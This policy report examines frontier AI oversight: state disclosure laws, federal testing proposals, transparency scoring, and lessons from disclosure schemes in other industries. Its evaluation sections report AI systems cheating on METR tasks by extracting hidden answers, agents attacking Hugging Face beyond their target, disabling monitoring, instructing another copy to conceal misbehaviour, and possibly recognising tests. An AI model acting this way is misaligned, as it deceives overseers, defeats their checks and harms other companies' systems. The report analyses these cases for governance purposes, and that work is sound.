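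The plan depends heavily on the agency that receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues say the agency needs enough security to protect the information, enough expertise to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. An agency with skilled scientists but no authority could learn from a report that a model is dangerous but do little more than write to its developer.

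When Kolt and colleagues wrote their paper, an executive order from President Biden already required developers to give the federal government the results of adversarial tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The state laws have since revived part of the idea through confidential incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. Khan also proposes that developers file unredacted copies of their transparency reports with a regulator, which could then check what they had removed.

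In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes extending disclosure to the use of AI in developers' own research. Developers would report each quarter how much of this research is done by AI systems and how closely people review that work, and would report any major change within four business days. The public would see summaries of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, while the rest stayed confidential. Developers would not be penalised for a truthful report alone, which should make them more willing to report bad news.

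### Government examiners and assigned verifiers

ARI proposes that the government examine developers as well as receive their reports. Its plan covers any company that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these companies' frameworks, and later revisions could not reduce the public's protection.

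One federal team would test the models, and another would inspect the companies continuously, as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest banks. The testers could find that a model has crossed a danger threshold without any response from its developer, and the inspectors could find that a developer never ran a test it had promised. Both teams would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

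Private verifiers could eventually help to check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough. This would prevent an undemanding framework from passing, as it could under the Illinois audit. It would also keep decisions about acceptable risk with public officials. ARI expects private verifiers to enter in stages, separately for each kind of risk:

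1. At first, the government conducts every examination.
2. Once the regulator certifies that enough qualified verifiers exist, each developer also hires one of its choice.
3. Later, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another. Federal examiners still carry out a share of the work.

The last stage addresses much of Weil's objection to verifiers that developers choose and pay. A developer could still pick a lenient verifier, but regulators would look more closely if its findings differed markedly from the assigned verifier's. Developers would pay through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer. Two verifiers using the same weak method could still agree on a wrong answer, so ARI wants federal examiners to be able to reproduce their work.

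ARI would also give senior officials emergency power to halt development, internal use or release. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The strongest argument for direct oversight is that insurers, auditors and customers can make an early release more expensive, but only the government can order the developer to stop.

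### A federal evaluator without a veto

Under OpenAI's proposal of June 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not stop a developer from releasing a model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

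Khan points out that this requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Suppose CAISI needed 30 days for each model, could test only one at a time, and had a deadline of 45 days. If five developers submitted models on the same day, CAISI would finish one in time and the other four could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a different one, in which testing would be modelled on aviation and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

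Khan also argues for government testing on practical grounds. The federal government relies on private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than a private evaluation industry could grow from almost nothing, and no developer would be paying its own examiner. The government also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that private evaluators lack, although CAISI's staff would need clearances and new agreements with other agencies to use them.

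### Staff, speed and secrecy

Supporters of direct oversight largely admit that agencies also lack staff and speed. ARI believes the government can maintain deep expertise but "probably cannot sustain the throughput" needed to examine every developer continuously. Its plan names five areas of risk, so five developers would require 25 examinations in each round, not counting those for new versions of their models.

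Funding would be part of the problem even if CAISI got the $100 million a year proposed in the draft Great American AI Act. According to Khan, running tests takes relatively little computing power, so the harder costs to meet are classified computing facilities and experts, whom AI companies can pay far more. Special hiring rules would let CAISI recruit faster but would not close the pay gap. Many recruits would also come from AI developers and might hope to return to them, so Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

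Legal definitions can take even longer than hiring. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan writes that four years later officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. Developers release several generations of models in that time. There is also no accepted way to measure loss of control or how fast AI improves itself. If CAISI develops those measurements with the companies, the companies will help decide what counts as dangerous. Khan would accept their technical help but have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to check them, and keep the final say.

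These shortages are a good reason to limit federal examiners to a few developers and the most serious risks, but a weaker reason to rely on private verifiers instead, because those firms would have to recruit many of the same people.

The insurance regulators in Schwarcz's study collected detailed data for years but kept it secret, so outsiders could not use it to judge their work. Secrecy could also hide a regulator's excessive strictness or favouritism towards one company. ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", though it gives no examples. If that is true, the public cannot tell whether officials are stopping dangerous models or delaying companies they dislike.

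If CAISI publishes its methods and findings and the developer publishes its own results, outside experts can notice when the two disagree and ask why. ARI would keep public frameworks and evaluation results alongside its federal examinations for publicly released models. Khan considers disclosure the part of a federal system that Congress could set up fastest, because developers and the states have already produced templates. Building a capable evaluator would take years, and if Congress overrode the state laws before it was ready, developers could spend that time without effective state or federal oversight.

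## Do disclosed evaluation results carry usable information?

Government examiners could demand a developer's raw test data, but most other readers have to start from what the developer publishes, mainly its framework and system cards. Shortly before California's law took effect, two groups of researchers scored AI companies' public disclosures, and both gave most of the companies low marks.

### Scores for what companies publish

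*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main model. The index covers the data and computing power behind the model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. Seven companies prepared reports for the researchers, who gathered information on the other six themselves. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these five companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

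Part of the fall may have come from the team changing many of the index's indicators and adding new companies in 2025. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The overall score is a poor guide to safety testing because much of it concerns other matters, such as training data. The findings on evaluations are more useful. Companies usually reported plenty of test results but explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill being tested.

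*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores what companies promise in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. By copying the best existing practice on every criterion, a typical developer could triple its score to 54 percent. The potential gain is largest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. In risk analysis they would score only 39 percent, which suggests that no company in the industry does it well yet.

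These percentages measure what the companies have written down, not whether their promises are good or whether they keep them. Another team might also have weighted the criteria differently.

The wording of a company's framework matters more than its score to a reader who wants to hold the company to it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and often leave it unclear who would decide. An auditor can hardly check whether a company paused "as appropriate", though they can check whether it held a promised review meeting. Several companies judge their own risk against what competitors do, so their standards could all fall together. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept.

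Better reporting standards would help readers interpret test results. In August 2025 a group of researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for what a model report should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. It covers what a test measures, how the evaluators ran it and how the result informed the developer's decision. A reader would need these details to understand a figure like the ratio of 2.5 in Anthropic's bioweapons trial.

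They would also show whether a system card's conclusion follows from its tests, which is sometimes doubtful. The researcher Luca Righetti argued in 2024 that OpenAI's published tests did not clearly establish its claim that the model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

### The first year under SB 53

California has required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of a breach. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group compared two public documents, OpenAI's framework and the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model that OpenAI was treating as "High" risk in cybersecurity.

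The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop any such model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

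The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The law worked as its supporters hoped in one respect. A small group with no special access noticed a possible violation by comparing two public documents, and OpenAI had to explain itself. But OpenAI interpreted its own rule in the same document where it applied the rule. The duty to justify material changes to a framework is much weaker if the developer can present a change as a clarification.

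OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about long-term autonomy. According to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, and it applied the cybersecurity safeguards anyway. It had no definitive test of long-term autonomy either, but it concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. The tests it did run may justify the difference, though an outside reader would still want to know how strong the evidence had to be in each case.

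Incident reports have been harder to use because they go to the state in confidence. In February 2026 California had not yet released its official reporting system, and developers had to use contact details on a website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The statute starts the reporting deadline when a developer "discovers" an incident but does not define the word, so the article advises companies to define it themselves. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover incidents late and can therefore report them late. Ziosi lists fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government among the things California still has to secure.

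The strongest legal action so far rests on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. No court has ruled on that claim. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

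The lawsuit also offers some evidence of what developers withhold. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is one side's account, but if a state with subpoena powers struggles to get a full list of incidents, an academic or a small customer has little hope of getting one.

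After the attack, OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to also require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### How one model gets several scores

An evaluation score depends heavily on the evaluator's choices, so readers would have trouble interpreting it even if a developer published every result in good faith.

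METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts.

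Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three.

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 percent and the time horizon is below 20 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the time horizon is above 20 hours.
- If the evaluator discards the three cheated attempts, the model has solved four out of seven, or 57 percent, and the estimate rests on fewer tasks.

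For GPT-5.6 Sol, the first method gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The second gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheated attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied instead on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

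A second example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It does not test safety, but tests for dangerous capabilities depend on the same kind of choices. The evaluator connects the model to the game through a *harness*, software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9 percent and cost less to run. Astra scored 96.7 percent in this harness even with its reasoning effort set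 to "none".

Mixing up the two leads to bad comparisons. Several news outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges making this mistake in its own launch coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra still scored about eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, so the progress was real, but the published comparison implied a ratio of nearly thirteen. OpenAI had already reported in July that changing two settings tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

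| Figure | Method | What someone who saw only this figure might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours** | Cheating counts as failure | The model is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, so existing prices and controls will do |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours** | METR discards cheated attempts | The model can handle nearly two weeks of skilled work, so it needs much closer supervision |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, over 270 hours** | Cheating counts as success | The model can do almost seven weeks of skilled work alone, so an insurer should charge far more or refuse cover |
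| **GPT-6 Astra, 62.7%** | Standard harness | The model is well ahead of its predecessor but still makes many mistakes in unfamiliar situations |
| **GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%** | Provider Adapter harness | The model has mastered this kind of problem and may need little supervision |

An insurer that saw only one of METR's three figures would not learn that the model had cheated by exploiting weaknesses in its tests, which may be the finding most relevant to a future claim. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the month after METR's report. In hindsight, METR's remarks about the cheating were a better warning than any of the three figures.

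Both ARC Prize scores are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. The Standard harness score is more useful to a buyer comparing suppliers. A buyer that plans to run Astra with OpenAI's own context features may get performance closer to the higher score. The higher score is also more relevant to an insurer worried about misuse, because a skilled attacker will use whatever setup works best. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 80 percent on a test like this, the choice of harness alone would have decided whether stricter safeguards applied. ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, but state law does not require developers to do the same when they summarise their tests.

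### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one sample from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test sample as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline.

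Anthropic found some evidence in 2025 that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though a model that recognises one may still behave as it would elsewhere. When the company suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the company's tests. A year later, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment.

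A reader who knows only how often a model misbehaved in tests cannot tell how often it would misbehave when it believes the situation is real, because it may act differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of test runs, recognises the test in 60 percent, and always behaves well when it does. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 40 percent of runs, so its rate when it believes the situation is real is 0.02 / 0.4 = 5 percent. If it recognised the test in 95 percent of runs, the same result would imply a rate of 40 percent. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, if a model treats an obviously artificial test as a game and misbehaves more than it would in real use.

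A perfect score is especially hard to interpret, because no such correction can change a zero. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or Astra may have recognised this kind of test. If both explanations would produce a zero, the score gives a reader who thought them equally likely beforehand no reason to prefer either one.

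METR raises the same difficulty about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because seeing it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An insurer that lowers the premium after every clean result could therefore lower it because a model hid its misbehaviour.

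Other information can help to separate the explanations. METR values the fact that OpenAI does not train its models against their *chain of thought*, the written reasoning they produce before an answer, because such training would push them to conceal their intentions. It also values OpenAI's monitoring of models inside the company. But according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR concludes that tests before release cannot settle whether a model has merely learned to evade its monitors, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to settle this.

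Evaluation awareness matters less in capability tests where the model tries its best. It becomes a problem when a dangerous model deliberately underperforms, because the low score makes the model look safe.

### From capability to expected loss

Suppose an insurer solved all these problems and learned exactly what a model could do. It would still not know what to charge. It needs an estimate of the yearly loss, which is roughly:

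expected loss ≈ exposure × probability of harm × severity

*Exposure* is the number of occasions when something could go wrong, such as the number of tasks customers give a model each year. The *probability* of harm on each occasion depends on the model's capability, its tendencies and its safeguards. *Severity* is the cost of the harm when it happens.

Suppose a model performs 100 million tasks a year with access to other companies' computers, and attempts something unauthorised in one task out of 10,000. One in ten of these attempts would succeed without safeguards, and the safeguards miss one in a hundred of those. The probability of a break-in per task is then 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10 million, which means an average of ten break-ins a year. If each costs $2 million, the expected annual loss is $20 million.

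A capability evaluation helps estimate only the one-in-ten chance that the model succeeds. If a new version were twice as likely to succeed, the expected loss would double to $40 million. But if the insurer knew only that the safeguards' miss rate was between one in 1,000 and one in ten, the expected loss for the original model could be anywhere from $2 million to $200 million, and a more precise capability score would hardly narrow that range. The expected loss would also rise to $200 million if customers used the original model ten times as much, with no change in any test result.

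The multiplication is a simplification, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past its safeguards. For catastrophes, the probabilities are far more uncertain, and an average hides how bad the worst case could be. A capability test also does little to help estimate severity. For example, the number of deaths from an engineered virus would depend on the virus and on how quickly health authorities responded.

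Capability results are most informative when they are convincingly low. If a model's attempts to cause harm could never succeed, the expected loss from them would be close to zero, regardless of its safeguards or how many people used it. A high score removes that reassurance, and the expected loss then depends on the safeguards and the number of users. Readers therefore most need a strong test when the reported score is low, which is also when developers gain most from a weak one.

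### What would make the results usable

Readers could do much more with evaluation results if developers published five further kinds of information:

| Information | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| **Elicitation effort**: the time, tools, harness and model version that evaluators used to draw out the model's abilities | Judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test |
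| **Safeguard tests**: the number of attempts, the methods and the share that got through | Estimate how much of the model's capability an attacker could actually use |
| **Incident counts**: the number and severity of incidents, with the number of tasks or test runs | Check the estimated probability of harm against experience |
| **Scale of use**: the volume of tasks and the share in which the model can act on outside systems | Estimate exposure |
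| **Changes since the test**: new versions, tools, permissions and safeguards | Decide whether the result still applies |

Incident counts need the most careful interpretation. OpenAI's 80 losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 test runs but much less so in 10 million. The figure also depends on what the company counts as a loss of control and how hard it looks. A developer that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as its models become safer, so an insurer that charged for each reported incident would discourage developers from looking. The insurer could avoid this by asking how each incident was discovered and charging more for those that an outsider noticed first.

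Information on the scale of use is especially scarce. Wan and colleagues found that companies were particularly secretive about how people use their models and what effects the models have, and did not expect market forces to make companies more open about many of the most opaque topics. Developers could publish usage figures as broad ranges to protect commercial secrets.

A score should appear with the date and setup of the test, because developers keep changing both the model and the systems around it. In ARC Prize's test, using a different harness with the same model changed Astra's score by more than 35 points.

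## Did mandatory disclosure change behaviour in other industries?

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to measure whether disclosure makes developers more careful. But governments have required other industries to publish safety and quality data for decades, and economists have studied several of these schemes. Restaurants, factories and hospitals appear to have changed their practices once their results became public, though the changes did not always make people safer.

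### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display their latest health inspection result on a card in the window. From January 1998 a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Cards for scores below 70 showed the number instead of a letter. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the result.

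Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions across California. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90, but two changes in the scoring rules account for roughly ten of those fifteen points. Jin and Leslie attribute an increase of 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, to compulsory display.

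The cards gave restaurant owners a financial reason to improve hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and lowered it by 1 percent at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

In some cities in the county that were slow to adopt the rule, restaurants received a card but could choose whether to display it. Their scores still rose by 3.9 percent. This could mean that having a standard, credible card matters more than making display compulsory, because restaurants with good grades will want to show them. Jin and Leslie are cautious about this reading, since owners may have improved their kitchens in the expectation that display would soon become compulsory.

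Their most influential finding was that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. This result helped make restaurant grades the standard example of successful disclosure, including in Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure*. Nearly thirty jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute that finding. They had accepted it while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, but found a problem when they extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the grade cards were introduced. As the outbreak faded, admissions fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading.

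Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, so the end of a regional outbreak could look like an effect of the restaurant grade cards. In the original study period, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17 percent after January 1998 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the neighbouring counties, which had no cards, and found the same apparent effect.

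In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirm that the decline is clear relative to central and northern California but statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

The evidence that the cards prevented illness is therefore weak, but they may have prevented some. Ho and colleagues say that even improved study designs could miss a substantial effect, because a small number of outbreaks causes most of the hospital admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Restaurants probably improved their scores because diners responded to them, but nobody has shown whether fewer diners fell ill.

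Scores can also become less reliable once they matter. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that grades had risen gradually in San Diego and that New York's inspectors scored inconsistently. A diner who sees only the letter in the window cannot detect either problem. Ho argues that publishing detailed inspection data lets intermediaries examine how well the whole system works. His argument is close to Schwarcz's case for full disclosure.

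An intermediary can also make existing data more useful by showing it where customers already look. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that when Yelp showed hygiene scores on restaurants' pages, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants with a warning became less likely to receive a second one.

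### The Toxics Release Inventory

Restaurant grades reach customers when they are choosing where to eat, but the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, depends much more on intermediaries. Factories that make or use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The first figures, published in 1989, covered 22,000 facilities and around 6 billion pounds of toxic substances, according to Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure*.

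*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about firms that reported higher releases, and that the reporting firms lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures were published. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell the most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. Reported releases nationwide fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994.

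These findings suggest that publication hurt polluters' share prices and that the polluters cleaned up in response. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) disputes this for oil refineries. All the companies' figures came out on the same day. If news about the oil price lowered oil shares that day, fifty companies would seem to have suffered for their pollution because of a single unrelated event. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on the share prices of petroleum companies.

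Bui did find that refineries became much cleaner, but she attributes much of the change to ordinary legal limits on other air pollutants, which also reduced toxic releases. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own goals for cutting toxic releases. She concludes that the inventory most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules. Her results may not apply to other industries. Nobody recorded factories' toxic releases before 1987, so they can't be compared before and after the inventory.

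Some of the reported decline may not have happened. Suppose a factory must report its releases of a chemical only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, it no longer has to report. It still releases nearly as much as the 2,000 pounds it released before, but the inventory shows a fall of 2,000 pounds. Bennear (2008) estimates in *What do we really know?* that such thresholds could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Ignoring the thresholds could also put up to 45 percent of factories in the wrong quarter of the rankings.

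The factories also measure their own releases, and for years the EPA checked only about fifty of them in its quality surveys. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings. It also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of data, 1 is the most common first digit, followed by 2, then 3, and so on, and invented figures tend to break this pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid broke it, though later work on the inventory as a whole found no sign of widespread manipulation.

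Even accurate totals can mislead if a pound of every chemical counts the same. A factory that releases 900 pounds of a mild irritant and 100 pounds of a carcinogen can halve its total without releasing any less of the carcinogen. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms in the inventory reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones.

Newspapers were probably the most important readers outside government. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) opens with two Chevron refineries that had similar emissions in 2003. Several newspapers near the refinery in Contra Costa County, California, published five articles about its emissions within two days of that year's data release. The refinery in Jackson County, Mississippi, had only one newspaper nearby and received no coverage. By 2009, emissions had fallen 50 percent at the California refinery and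 7 percent at the Mississippi one.

California differs from Mississippi in many ways, so Campa then looked at thousands of factories, comparing those in the same industry, county and year. She estimates that moving a factory from an area with very few newspapers to one with very many would lower its emissions by 15 percent. The effect was strongest in industries that sell mainly to consumers. But she estimates that total emissions would have been only 3 percent higher if there had been no newspapers near any factory.

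Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter found that after local newspapers closed, nearby facilities of listed companies committed 1.1 percent more violations of the law and their penalties rose by 15.2 percent. The study examined press scrutiny in general, not disclosure laws, but it suggests that published data will have less effect if the people who used to read it lose their jobs.

### Report cards for heart surgery

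In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital would not look bad merely for treating difficult cases. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly Medicare patients to study how these report cards changed treatment.

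The report cards' one clear benefit was that a larger share of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complicated cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards did not cover. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards increased spending and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients, and did more harm than good at least in the short run.

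Hospitals could benefit from turning patients away because their surgeons know things that the adjustment formula leaves out. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients, and the surgeons agree with the formula's prediction that three will die. Ten more patients need surgery. The formula gives each a 5 percent chance of dying, but the surgeons can see that the real risk is 10 percent. If the hospital operates on all ten, it should expect four deaths in total, while the formula predicts only 3.5. The hospital would look worse than average for taking these patients, even if surgery was their best chance of survival.

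Phillip Leslie saw the same danger in applying his restaurant result to other industries. He told Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers graded by a report card might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria were not ideal for patients.

### When experts are the main readers

Schemes that publish data mainly for experts are the closest precedents for the AI laws. Careful measurements of their effects are harder to find.

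Ratings of 401(k) pension plans are the most encouraging example. Employers choose the plan, so a rating can influence one informed buyer instead of thousands of savers. Fees are also easy to compare and hard to disguise. But lawsuits against employers and the spread of cheap index funds also put pressure on fees, so the ratings may have done less to lower them than Schwarcz claims.

Mortgage lenders have had to disclose where they lend since the 1970s. Since 1990, they have also had to disclose each applicant's race and income, and whether the applicant got the loan. Few borrowers read this data, but journalists, community groups and bank regulators do. In 1988, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used lending data to show that the city's banks made far fewer home loans in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones with similar incomes.

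Lenders often replied to such findings that the data left out applicants' credit histories. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore collected that information from lenders, and its economists still found that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than similar white ones, though critics questioned the quality of the data. Outsiders could suspect discrimination from the public data but could not settle the question, so it took an institution with access to private records to investigate. An auditor with similar access could investigate a suspicious gap in an AI developer's transparency report.

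Credit rating agencies suggest that expert readers are not enough to make disclosure change behaviour. Professional investors could understand the agencies' published track records, but agencies reportedly gained nothing from being more accurate. Issuers chose the agency and cared more about getting a high rating than an accurate one.

Data on insurance claims would test Schwarcz's argument most directly, but state regulators kept most companies' figures confidential, so researchers could not observe the effects of publishing them. Schwarcz notes that federal health-care reform required the publication of claim payment information, which may eventually allow a comparison. We cannot tell from the investigation that followed the Californian nurses' complaint whether insurers went on to deny fewer claims.

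### Five conditions

Disclosure seems to work best when the measure is comparable across companies and hard to game, the outcomes are frequent enough to count, and some readers have a stake in the result and can switch to an alternative. The table gives a rough assessment of each scheme.

| | Comparable measure | Frequent outcomes | Readers with a stake | Alternatives | Hard to game | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
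| **Restaurant grades** | Yes, though inspectors vary | Inspections yes, serious illness no | Diners | Many | Partly: officials set the score but may become lenient | Better scores; effect on illness disputed |
| **Toxics inventory** | Partly: pounds of very different chemicals | Yes, yearly figures | Neighbours, newspapers, state governments | Few for neighbours | No: factories report on themselves | Large reported fall; the inventory's share of it uncertain |
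| **Heart surgery report cards** | Yes, adjusted death rates | Yes | Patients and their doctors | Usually other hospitals | No: hospitals can avoid risky patients | Better matching; worse results for sicker patients |
| **401(k) plan data** | Yes, especially fees | Yes | Employers and savers | Many | Mostly | Probably lower fees |
| **Mortgage data** | Yes, but without credit histories | Yes | Community groups, journalists, regulators | Other lenders | Partly: lenders can discourage people from applying | Public scrutiny; effect on lending hard to isolate |
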